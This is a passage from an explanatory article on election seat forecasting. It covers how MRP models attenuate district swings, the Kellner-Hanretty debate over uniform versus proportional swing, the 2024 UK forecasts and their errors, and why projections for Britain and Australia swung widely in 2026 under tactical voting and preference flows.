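Unwinding reduced the RMSE of these seven totals from 32 to 15 seats. It improved the forecasts for Labour, the Conservatives and the SNP but worsened those for the Liberal Democrats, Reform UK and the Greens.

The table also shows that unwinding accounts for most of the gap in seats between Focaldata and Survation, which did not unwind its estimates. Their national vote shares for Labour and the Conservatives each differed by only 0.7 points, yet Focaldata forecast 40 more Conservative seats. Without unwinding, Focaldata would have forecast 68 Conservative seats, the same as Survation, and only 6 more Labour seats than Survation.

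Focaldata said the adjustment partly reflected a political judgement that losses steeper than proportional were unlikely. It acknowledged that it did not know where the swing would fall between uniform and proportional. It said the Conservatives could win about 60 seats if it had unwound the estimates too far.

### Kellner's objection and Hanretty's reply

Peter Kellner, a former president of YouGov, had been criticising MRP forecasts on these grounds for a year. In Prospect's *Don’t believe that Labour landslide poll* (2023), he accepted the vote shares from a Focaldata survey of more than 10,000 people, which put Labour at 45% and the Conservatives at 30%, but not the seats Focaldata derived from them.

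| Method | Labour seats | Conservative seats |
|---|---|---|
| Focaldata's MRP | 470 | 129 |
| Uniform swing from the same vote shares | 359 | 216 |

In the district of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, the Conservatives had led Labour by 64% to 16% in 2019. Uniform swing would have left them ahead by 49% to 28%, but the MRP forecast had them ahead by only 39% to 37%. Kellner argued that MRP inherently predicts that a declining party will lose the most votes where it is strongest. He acknowledged that this had happened in 2015 to Labour in Scotland and to the Liberal Democrats across Britain. But he wrote that in the main contests between Labour and the Conservatives, uniform swing had prevailed at every general election of the modern era. He predicted that MRP would exaggerate Conservative losses, and that the error would grow with the size of the swing.

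In spring 2024, Kellner compared two MRP forecasts in Prospect's *A recent poll predicted a 468 seat Labour landslide*. Survation had Labour ahead by 19 points and forecast a majority of 286, while YouGov had it ahead by 17 points and forecast a majority of 156. The majorities differed by 130, but Kellner estimated that a traditional projection would turn the 2-point difference in leads into a difference of about 20.

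He also found about 30 districts where Survation's forecast seemed implausible. In ten Labour strongholds, it showed swings of at least 3 points to the Conservatives, despite a national swing of 15.5 points to Labour. In another ten, it showed Labour rising from a distant third place to win, although the Liberal Democrats were the obvious challengers.

Mark Pack compared the same forecasts in *MRP vs MRP* (2024), published in his polling newsletter, The Week in Polls. In the 37 districts where the Conservatives had been weakest in 2019, Survation predicted that their vote share would rise by 0.1 points on average, while YouGov predicted a fall of 1.8. Across the country, Survation predicted that the Conservative share would rise in 23 districts and YouGov in only two. Pack noted that in 1997, when the national fall was smaller, the Conservative share had risen in only two districts. Survation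 also predicted that the Liberal Democrats would double their number of seats nationally but lose 17 or 18 points in Bath, Twickenham and St Albans, which they already held.

Chris Hanretty, who had worked closely on Survation's model, accepted in *Why is the MRP so variable* (2024) that MRP estimates implied a proportional swing and that past British swings had been closer to uniform. But he rejected Kellner's conclusion that the method must therefore be wrong. Many people surveyed months before an election have not yet heard which parties can win locally, so they have little reason to vote tactically. As the campaign informs them, their answers should depend more on the local contest, and estimates from a model fitted to those answers should show a swing closer to uniform.

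He tested this with successive waves of the British Election Study, beginning in February 2014. For each English district, he counted how many respondents chose each of eight options, including not voting. A small model predicted those counts from the previous local vote shares of the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens. It had 40 parameters, compared with nearly 10,000 in Survation's model.

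Hanretty then calculated how much the predicted Liberal Democrat share rose for each extra point the party had won locally at the previous election. Under uniform swing, it would rise by one point. In the first wave it rose by a third of a point, so two districts that had differed by 30 points would differ by only 10 in the forecast. Between elections the figure was generally a third to a half, but it rose sharply around election time. Just before the 2017 election, the top of its confidence interval was only slightly below one. The model did not change, so the difference must have come from respondents' answers.

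The test supports his explanation for the Liberal Democrats, who depend heavily on tactical votes and whose support is unusually concentrated. It provides less evidence about Conservative strongholds, where voters know who can win without a campaign telling them. The figure also remained quite low just before the 2015 election, when the Liberal Democrats were losing many of their old districts. Hanretty warned that the new boundaries might weaken the link with past results in 2024, and that forecasters had no easy way to correct for this.

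### Which side the result supported

Fisher and Dibden published their review of earlier heavy defeats eight days before the election. The table gives six of their cases.

| Party and election | Fall in vote, points | Pattern across districts |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, 1983 | 9 | Fairly uniform |
| Conservatives, 1997 | 11 | Mostly uniform |
| Conservatives, 1945 | 15 | Somewhat proportional |
| Liberal Democrats, 2015 | 15.5 | Close to uniform in strongholds, proportional or steeper where weak |
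| Labour in Scotland, 2015 | 18 | Broadly proportional |
| Progressive Conservatives, Canada, 1993 | 27 | Steeper than proportional in strongholds |

Uniform swing described the two smallest falls well but most of the larger ones badly. The Liberal Democrats in 2015 were a partial exception because voters stayed loyal to sitting members. The party's vote fell by 14.9 points where the sitting member stood again and by 24.6 where it ran a new candidate. The Conservatives had also lost more than proportionally in their safest districts in 1906, and in their very safest in 1929. Kellner's rule therefore rested mainly on elections with much smaller swings than the polls predicted for 2024.

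At the election, the Conservatives fell from 45% to 24%, and their losses were broadly proportional. Jennings, Furlong and colleagues (2024) found in *Fragmented and Dealigned* that the party's vote fell most where it had started highest. *Breaking Blue* (2024), an analysis of the defeat by the think tank Onward, also describes the swing as proportional. In 2023 Kellner had thought it implausible that Liz Truss would lose her large majority, as Focaldata forecast, but she did lose her district.

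Uniform swing would have understated the Conservative defeat. Applied to Survation's final vote shares, it gave the Conservatives 195 seats, 74 more than they won, and the Liberal Democrats 36, half as many as they won. The pollster Anthony Wells, quoted in The Week in Polls, thought that without MRP, people would have spent the campaign speculating about a hung parliament.

But Kellner was right that some models spread support too evenly. Pack had inferred from Hanretty's reply that Survation's forecast would come to resemble YouGov's as the election approached. Survation's forecast for the Liberal Democrats did, rising from 22 seats in the spring to 59 in July, while their forecast vote rose by only about a point. The party won 72, as YouGov had predicted. The forecasts for the Conservatives stayed far apart, with Survation predicting 68 seats and YouGov 102. The Conservatives won 121.

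Hanretty expected campaigns to bring voters' answers closer to uniform swing, but this does not explain the Conservative result, since the actual swing was proportional too. He made a stronger argument on the eve of the election, when he wrote in *Why wait for Survation?* that no rule guaranteed a uniform swing after such a large change.

### Survation's forecast with the correct national vote

The final Survation forecast gave Labour 470 seats, with a 95% interval of 439 to 500. Hanretty had said Labour would almost certainly win more than the 418 seats it took in 1997. He had been especially careful about this claim because his 2015 forecast had almost ruled out the Conservative majority that followed.

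Hanretty had checked his forecast against simpler methods. John Curtice had calculated that uniform swing would give Labour about 370 seats, which Hanretty regarded as a plausible minimum. Results from other elections under the plurality rule suggested that a party 19 points ahead would win about 442. But both checks relied on the national vote shares in the polls, so neither could reveal an error in those shares. Hanretty had called such an error the greatest risk and noted that a recent poll by the firm Verian put Labour at only 36%. He discounted that poll partly because an earlier Verian survey, based on a random sample, had agreed with his model.

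The day after the election, Hanretty (2024), in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, set out what had gone wrong. The model had put Labour at 40.7% of the vote, 6 points too high, and the Conservatives at 22.5%, almost 2 points too low. Its 95% interval for Labour's vote ran from 38% to 43%, well above the actual 34.7%. An interval that narrow left too little room for an error shared by all the polls. (The text of the post-mortem puts the error in Labour's seats at 65, but its table gives 59, which matches the forecast and the result.)

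To separate the polling error from the conversion of votes into seats, Hanretty gave each respondent a weight:

weight = party's actual vote share / party's forecast vote share

Each Labour supporter therefore counted as 0.85 of a person (34.7/40.7), and each Conservative as 1.08. People who did not intend to vote kept a weight of 1. He then reran the model with the weighted answers. The table compares the two forecasts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

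| Party | Original forecast | With the correct national vote | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 470 (439–500) | 406 (366–448) | 411 |
| Conservative | 68 (40–100) | 112 (72–154) | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 59 (48–70) | 66 (55–79) | 72 |
| SNP | 14 (7–23) | 15 (7–27) | 9 |
| Reform UK | 15 (5–27) | 17 (6–33) | 5 |
| Green | 4 (1–7) | 8 (3–14) | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 3 (1–5) | 4 (2–6) | 4 |

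The reweighted model missed Labour's total by only 5 seats and the Conservatives' by 9. This is strong evidence that a wrong estimate of the national vote caused most of the error in the seat totals. The reweighted model could not have served as a forecast, since nobody knew the correct weights before the election.

Reform UK's result still fell outside its interval. The original forecast got the party's national vote almost exactly right, so the error came from misjudging where its support was. Hanretty attributes this partly to the Brexit Party not standing in many districts in 2019. A model that can't pinpoint a party's strongholds may give it a modest chance in many districts, and those chances can add up to too many seats.

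Reweighting improved the district estimates much less than the totals. The RMSE of district vote shares fell only from 5.55 to 5.08 points, so most of the local error did not come from errors in the national vote. The largest errors were in districts such as Blackburn, where an independent did well, and North Shropshire, where the Liberal Democrats had since won a by-election but the model used past votes from the 2019 general election.

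Uniform swing was less accurate than MRP at district level. Its root-mean-square error was 7.61 points with Survation's own national shares and 7.07 points with the actual shares. MRP's advantage came from the larger parties and independents. Uniform swing with the actual national shares was more accurate for the SNP, Plaid Cymru and the Greens.

Hanretty tested two other explanations with a faster approximation of the model. Changing the minimum likelihood of voting required for a respondent to be counted made almost no difference. Using only the most recent interviews left Labour's share largely unchanged and worsened the underestimate of the Conservatives. He concluded that the sample was unrepresentative in ways the model did not correct.

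### Does unwinding hide a biased sample?

Hanretty argues against unwinding because it can improve a seat total for the wrong reason. A sample with too many Labour supporters produces too many Labour seats. Unwinding the Conservatives' vote keeps more of their strongholds Conservative in the forecast, which reduces Labour's total. If a forecaster unwinds the results from such a sample, the errors partly cancel out, and the more accurate seat total hides the problem with the sample.

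A seat total can be a misleading measure of a forecast's accuracy. Uniform swing, applied to Survation's inflated Labour vote, gave Labour 379 seats. This was 32 too few, while the MRP forecast gave Labour 59 too many. But the MRP forecast was closer to the actual district vote shares. Focaldata had already suggested in *Bi_Focal #17* that uniform swing applied to an exaggerated Labour lead might come close to the correct number of seats.

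In Survation's reweighted forecast, the district shares of the three parties with the most seats showed no sign of attenuation. Hanretty therefore saw no reason to think that moving the estimates closer to uniform swing would have improved the model. The estimates for the Greens and Reform UK still showed attenuation, so his argument is weaker for those parties.

A rough calculation with Focaldata's figures supports part of his argument. Correcting a 7.9-point error in Labour's lead over the Conservatives reduced Survation's Labour total by 64 seats. Focaldata overstated the lead by 6.5 points, so if its seats responded in the same way, correcting the vote would have reduced its Labour total by about 53. Labour would then have had about 391 seats with unwinding, which is too low, and 423 without it, which is too high. The actual Conservative total also fell between the two estimates, which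 were about 144 seats with unwinding and 104 without it. The models differ, so these numbers are only approximate, but they suggest that Focaldata's adjustment was about twice as strong as it should have been and that the biased sample hid the excess.

YouGov defends unwinding as a way to handle a change so large that past elections offered no precedent. The company credits it with correctly predicting Conservative wins in Hereford and South Herefordshire, Huntingdon, and Broxbourne. These three successes are weak evidence unless we also know how many districts the adjustment got wrong.

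YouGov's district vote shares are better evidence for unwinding. Their RMSE was 3.2 points, the lowest of any model on the leaderboard, compared with 4.8 for Survation. Errors that cancel out in the seat totals do not cancel out in this score, so YouGov must have been better at estimating how support varied between districts. But the improvement may not have come from unwinding, because YouGov also had a larger sample, its own panel and a different model. Focaldata also unwound its estimates, and its RMSE was 4.5, only slightly better than Survation's.

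In its 2025 review, Focaldata still favoured correcting for attenuation but objected that unwinding was partly arbitrary, because a party's votes may not be spread as they were in the past. It has replaced unwinding with a method it calls regradienting, which estimates the spread from the survey. Applied to the 2024 data, regradienting estimated the spread of district vote shares more accurately than the original MRP did for five of the seven main parties, and almost exactly for the Conservatives. It would also have brought the seat totals for the Liberal Democrats, Reform UK and the Greens closer to the results. Focaldata did not finish the method in time for its published forecast, so it has yet to show that regradienting works when the result is unknown.

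## Why do seat forecasts move so much when many parties are close?

Under the plurality rule, a party gains a seat by overtaking the leader in a district, so the number of seats it gains from an extra point of the vote depends on how many districts it is narrowly losing. When several parties each have 20 to 30% of the national vote, many districts are close to a tie, and a shift of 2 or 3 points can change dozens of winners. Projections for Britain and Australia swung widely in 2026, partly for this reason. Neither country has held a general election since, so these projections can't be checked against a result.

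### A district with three contenders

Suppose a forecast puts parties A, B and C at 31, 30 and 29% in a district, with 10% for minor parties. The table shows how small errors change the winner.

| What happens | A, % | B, % | C, % | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is exactly right | 31 | 30 | 29 | A |
| A loses 1 point to B | 30 | 31 | 29 | B |
| C takes 1 point from A and half a point from B | 30 | 29.5 | 30.5 | C |
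| C takes 3 points from the minor parties | 31 | 30 | 32 | C |

The Curtice-Firth formula, with the values its inventors chose, gives the three parties win probabilities of 39, 34 and 27%. Party A is the forecast winner, but it has a 61% chance of losing the seat.

Some of the movement in published seat projections comes from counting each district for its projected leader, which is less stable than adding up each party's probabilities of winning. In Survation's July 2026 model, Reform UK led in 227 districts and Labour in 197, a gap of 30, but their expected totals were 216 and 206, a gap of 10 (*Who's in Second Place?*, 2026).

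### Why more parties mean more close districts

If a party gains 1 point everywhere and the leader in a district loses 1, the gap between them narrows by 2 points. The party therefore wins every such district where it had trailed by less than 2 points.

The number of close districts grows with the number of serious parties. Suppose several parties have equal national support, and each party's district shares vary independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner's lead is then below 2 points in about 11% of districts with two parties, 16% with three and 19% with four. The percentage rises because there are more pairs of parties that could nearly tie for first place. Two parties form one pair, three form three and four form six.

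In this example, a party gains about as many seats per point of vote share with three parties as with two, even though more districts are close, because it is involved in only two-thirds of the close contests. But it holds a third of the seats instead of half, so the same gain or loss is a larger share of its total. It can also lose seats without losing votes if one rival takes votes from another.

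The spread of support also matters, since halving the standard deviation to 5 points would nearly double the percentages of close districts. In its September model, More in Common (2026) projected an average winning margin of 7.8 points, down from 16.2 at the 2024 election. The winner led by less than 5 points in 302 of the 631 districts, and by less than 1 point in 82. Some of this closeness may come from the model, because attenuation makes districts look more alike than they are. Other firms found fewer close districts. Survation's September model, for example, had 200 with margins below 5 points.

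A party's seat forecast moves much less when the party has comfortable local leads. The autumn models gave the Liberal Democrats 10 or 11% of the vote, and their seat forecasts ranged only from 61 to 71. Thompson (2026) reports in *2029 Is Likely To Be The Last Election Held Under FPTP* that just 7% of the seats YouGov gave them were close, compared with two-thirds of Reform's.

### How many seats a point was worth

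In July, More in Common projected 293 seats for Reform and 110 for Labour. In September, after Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Labour leader, it projected 147 for Reform and 250 for Labour. The Conservatives' projected total rose by 29 seats, although their own vote changed only slightly.

Electoral Calculus' *MRP Poll September 2026* (2026) put Labour at 288 seats and the Conservatives at 165, while its *MRP Poll October 2026* (2026) put them at 353 and 90. Earlier, YouGov's projection for Reform rose from 271 seats in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) to 311 in its next model that September.

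The table gives the changes between successive models from the same company. The vote changes come from rounded figures.

| Models compared | Party | Change in vote, points | Change in seats | Seats per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More in Common, July to September 2026 | Labour | +5 | +140 | 28 |
| | Reform UK | −3 | −146 | 49 |
| Survation, July to September 2026 | Labour | +2 | +66 | 33 |
| | Reform UK | −2 | −63 | 32 |
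| Electoral Calculus, September to October 2026 | Labour | +3 | +65 | 22 |
| | Conservative | −2 | −75 | 38 |
| | Reform UK | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| YouGov, June to September 2025 | Reform UK | +1 | +40 | 40 |

In a parliament of 650, a swing ratio of 2, which Linzer found for the largest Canadian parties in 1979, would give a party 13 more seats for each point of the vote it gained. Most figures in the table are two to four times as high, but they overstate the effect of a party's own votes because its rivals' vote shares changed too. When Reform gained 1 point in 2025, Labour lost 2, so the gap between them changed by 3 points.

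The Conservatives' loss of 75 seats has a similar explanation. Labour's national lead over them grew from 5 points to 10. If the change had been the same everywhere, Labour would have overtaken them wherever it had trailed them by less than 5 points. The number of seats they lost per point is also uncertain because of rounding. The published fall from 20% to 18% could be anything from 1 to 3 points, which would mean between 25 and 75 seats per point.

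A small swing in votes can therefore erase a large lead in seats. Labour was 103 seats ahead of Reform in More in Common's September model, but the company calculated that a 2-point swing from Labour to Reform would make Reform the largest party. A 3-point swing the other way would give Labour a majority.

### Did voters change their minds?

Much of the movement since the spring reflects a real change in opinion. In *Would Andy Burnham win an early election?*, Kellner (2026) averaged the polls of five companies in early November, so one company's methods could not have produced the changes since May: Labour had risen 10 points to 29%, Reform had fallen 6 points to 21%, and the Conservatives had risen 4 points to 22%.

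The change between Electoral Calculus' September and October models is harder to interpret. Burnham was already prime minister during both sets of interviews, and the company used the same panel and described the same treatment of undecided voters. If its samples of 5,549 and 6,699 people were random, the standard error of the change would be 0.8 points for Labour and 0.7 for the Conservatives. Real polls vary more than random samples, but Labour's 3-point rise was probably genuine. YouGov also found that Labour rose, from 24% in *Voting intention, 27-28 September 2026* (2026) to 27% in *Voting intention, 4-5 October 2026* (2026).

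The Conservative fall is more doubtful. YouGov's polls had the party at 19% in late September and 20% a week later, and *Voting intention, 8-9 November 2026* (2026) had it at 21%. A fall of a point or two, even if partly due to chance, could have removed dozens of seats from the projection.

Comparing projections that different companies made at about the same time helps isolate the effects of method. Survation's *First Past the Post, but only just* (2026) projected Reform as the largest party, based on interviews with 10,014 people in late July. In the same week, the website UK Polling Report projected Labour as the largest, with 209 seats (Jones (2026), *Burnham rules out early election as poll puts Labour on 209 seats*). Survation had the two parties only 0.4 points apart, so a tiny difference in their votes could decide which came first.

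The next table compares four models from September. The seats for YouGov come from YouGov's own announcement, and the vote shares from Thompson.

| Model | Labour | Reform UK | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survation | 28%, 272 seats | 24%, 153 seats | 85 seats |
| Electoral Calculus, with tactical voting | 25%, 288 seats | 22%, 84 seats | 20%, 165 seats |
| Electoral Calculus, without tactical voting | 24%, 261 seats | 21%, 127 seats | 20%, 145 seats |
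| YouGov | 24%, 241 seats | 22%, 123 seats | 21%, 130 seats |
| More in Common | 26%, 250 seats | 24%, 147 seats | 22%, 125 seats |

YouGov and Electoral Calculus estimated almost the same vote shares, but Electoral Calculus gave Labour 47 more seats and Reform 39 fewer. Most of the difference came from Electoral Calculus's adjustment for tactical voting. Without it, the gaps shrink to 20 seats for Labour and 4 for Reform.

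Survation finished its interviews on 4 September, the day Electoral Calculus began. Even without tactical voting, Electoral Calculus gave the Conservatives 60 more seats than Survation did. Survation's model put Labour's vote 4 points higher than Electoral Calculus's did, but gave the party only 11 more seats. A week of changing opinion can't explain differences this large.

Companies polling on the same days also estimated different national vote shares. Electoral Calculus interviewed people from 25 September to 2 October and put Labour 7 points ahead of Reform. YouGov's poll of 27–28 September had Reform 1 point ahead. One possible reason is that Electoral Calculus assumes undecided voters will vote as they did in 2024, when Labour won far more votes than Reform. This could explain a persistent difference between the companies, but not the change from one Electoral Calculus model to the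 next.

By late autumn, several projections showed a Labour majority. Electoral Calculus' average of polls gave Labour 365 seats at the end of October and placed Reform fourth (Mahmood (2026), in *Labour predicted to win overall majority if general election were held today*). Its average of polls taken between 2 and 26 November gave Labour 346 seats, the Conservatives 141 and Reform 61 (Mahmood (2026), in *Labour set for a comfortable majority if general election were held today*). Labour's vote was 28% in both the November average and the company's October model, but the November average gave the Conservatives 51 more seats. The October model used a single survey, so some of this difference may come from combining many polls.

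### Tactical voting as a modelling choice

A tactical voter supports a less preferred party because it has a better chance of defeating a party the voter dislikes. Suppose Reform has 32% in a district, the Conservatives 29% and Labour 24%. If a third of Labour's voters switch to the Conservatives, the Conservatives win by 37% to 32%, though just over an eighth would be enough for them to win.

A forecaster can use people's stated voting intentions unchanged, or identify the likely contenders in each district and move some voters towards them to account for tactical voting. Moving voters requires an assumption about how many will switch. The forecaster must also avoid counting tactical voters twice, because some have already named their tactical choice in the survey.

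The assumption about tactical voting can affect a seat forecast as much as a substantial change in opinion. In Electoral Calculus' September model, tactical voting raised Labour from 261 to 288 seats and the Conservatives from 145 to 165, and cut Reform from 127 to 84. In October it took only 5 seats from Reform. Before the tactical voting adjustment, Reform led in 41 fewer districts in October than in September, so tactical voters had fewer of its seats to overturn, but this explains only part of the smaller effect.

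In an October 2025 model, the company gave Reform 445 seats without tactical voting and 367 with it. It told Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking organisation, that both predictions were valid and that the choice between them might depend on personal judgement. More in Common estimated that tactical voting could add 25 seats to Labour's September total.

Surveys give some support for adjusting forecasts for tactical voting. In research by Electoral Calculus and the polling company Find Out Now, more than a third of Labour voters said they would vote Conservative to keep Reform out. YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in September 2026?* (2026) also found more pro-Labour tactical voting than in February. Thompson reports that, in that study, 43% of Labour voters would back the Conservatives against Reform, up from 22% in February 2025. Conservatives were less willing to help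 Reform, and at most 40% would vote for it to defeat a party of the left.

But people who say they would vote tactically may not do so. Survation asked voters to rank the parties and compared their rankings with the likely contenders in their districts. It found that 21% supported a party with no chance locally and said they would switch in a two-party race. Only 3.5% were already voting tactically. The table shows how Survation's projections for Reform vary with the number of willing voters who switch.

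| Willing voters who switch | Reform UK seats |
|---|---|
| No more than now | 153 |
| Half | 101 |
| All | 62 |

If all tactical voters switched, some would switch to Reform, raising its average vote from 32% to 36% in the districts it lost. It would lose them because its strongest opponent would gain even more.

Recent by-elections suggest that some voters do switch. In Gorton and Denton, the Greens rose from 13.2% in 2024 to 40.7% and won, beating their average in local polls by 10 points. In Makerfield, where Labour was better placed to defeat Reform, the Green vote fell from 4.4% to 0.7%, and Labour beat its polls by 8.4 points. Thompson found the same pattern in Runcorn and Helsby, where Labour beat its polls by 4.7 points.

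Three by-elections cannot show how many people will vote tactically across Britain. Voters in a by-election hear a lot about who can win locally, but Survation found that many people do not know which two parties are competitive in their own district, especially where the leading parties have changed since 2024. It also found no more tactical voting in close districts than in others. A model that assumes every willing voter will choose the correct challenger therefore probably exaggerates the effect of tactical voting. For his own seat estimate, Kellner assumed a smaller effect than the maximum in the polls.

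### Preferences in Australia

Australian voters rank the candidates for the House of Representatives, as voters in New South Wales do in state elections. When a candidate is eliminated, their ballots pass to the voters' next choices, so people can support a small party and still influence the final contest. A forecaster must therefore predict first preferences, the order of elimination and where the eliminated candidates' ballots will go.

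The invented district below shows why the extra steps matter. Labor has 38% of first preferences in every case.

| One Nation–Liberal, % | Eliminated first | Where its ballots go | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32–30 | Liberal | 65% to One Nation, 35% to Labor | One Nation wins, 51.5–48.5 |
| 32–30 | Liberal | 55% to One Nation, 45% to Labor | Labor wins, 51.5–48.5 |
| 30.5–31.5 | One Nation | 75% to Liberal, 25% to Labor | Liberal wins, 54.4–45.6 |

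In the last row, 1.5 points have moved from One Nation to the Liberals, which changes who reaches the final two. Labor leads first preferences by at least 6 points in every row but wins in only one.

The rise of One Nation, a right-wing populist party, has made close contests among several parties common in projections. The polling company DemosAU has published four MRP projections since the 2025 election. A majority requires 76 of the 150 seats.

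| Interviews | Labor | Liberal-National coalition | One Nation | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 election result | 94 | 43 | 0 | 13 |
| October–November 2025 | 98 | 29 | 12 | 11 |
| January–March 2026 | 83 | 9 | 52 | 6 |
| May–July 2026 | 68 | 13 | 60 | 9 |
| August–September 2026 | 84 | 34 | 24 | 8 |

One Nation's projected total fell by 36 seats between the last two models, while the coalition's rose by 21 and Labor's by 16. Like DemosAU, RedBridge and Accent projected a high total for One Nation earlier in the year. Their model, based on interviews in late April and May, gave it 53 seats.

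Past preference flows offer limited guidance for these contests, because One Nation rarely reached the final two in 2025. A by-election in Farrer, New South Wales, on 9 May 2026 provides one partial check. The RedBridge model predicted that One Nation would win 35% of first preferences there and 63% of the final count. One Nation won 39.5% of first preferences but only 57.5% of the final count. The model placed the leading independent behind the coalition, but she finished ahead of both coalition parties and reached the final two. The model also included Labor, which did not stand.
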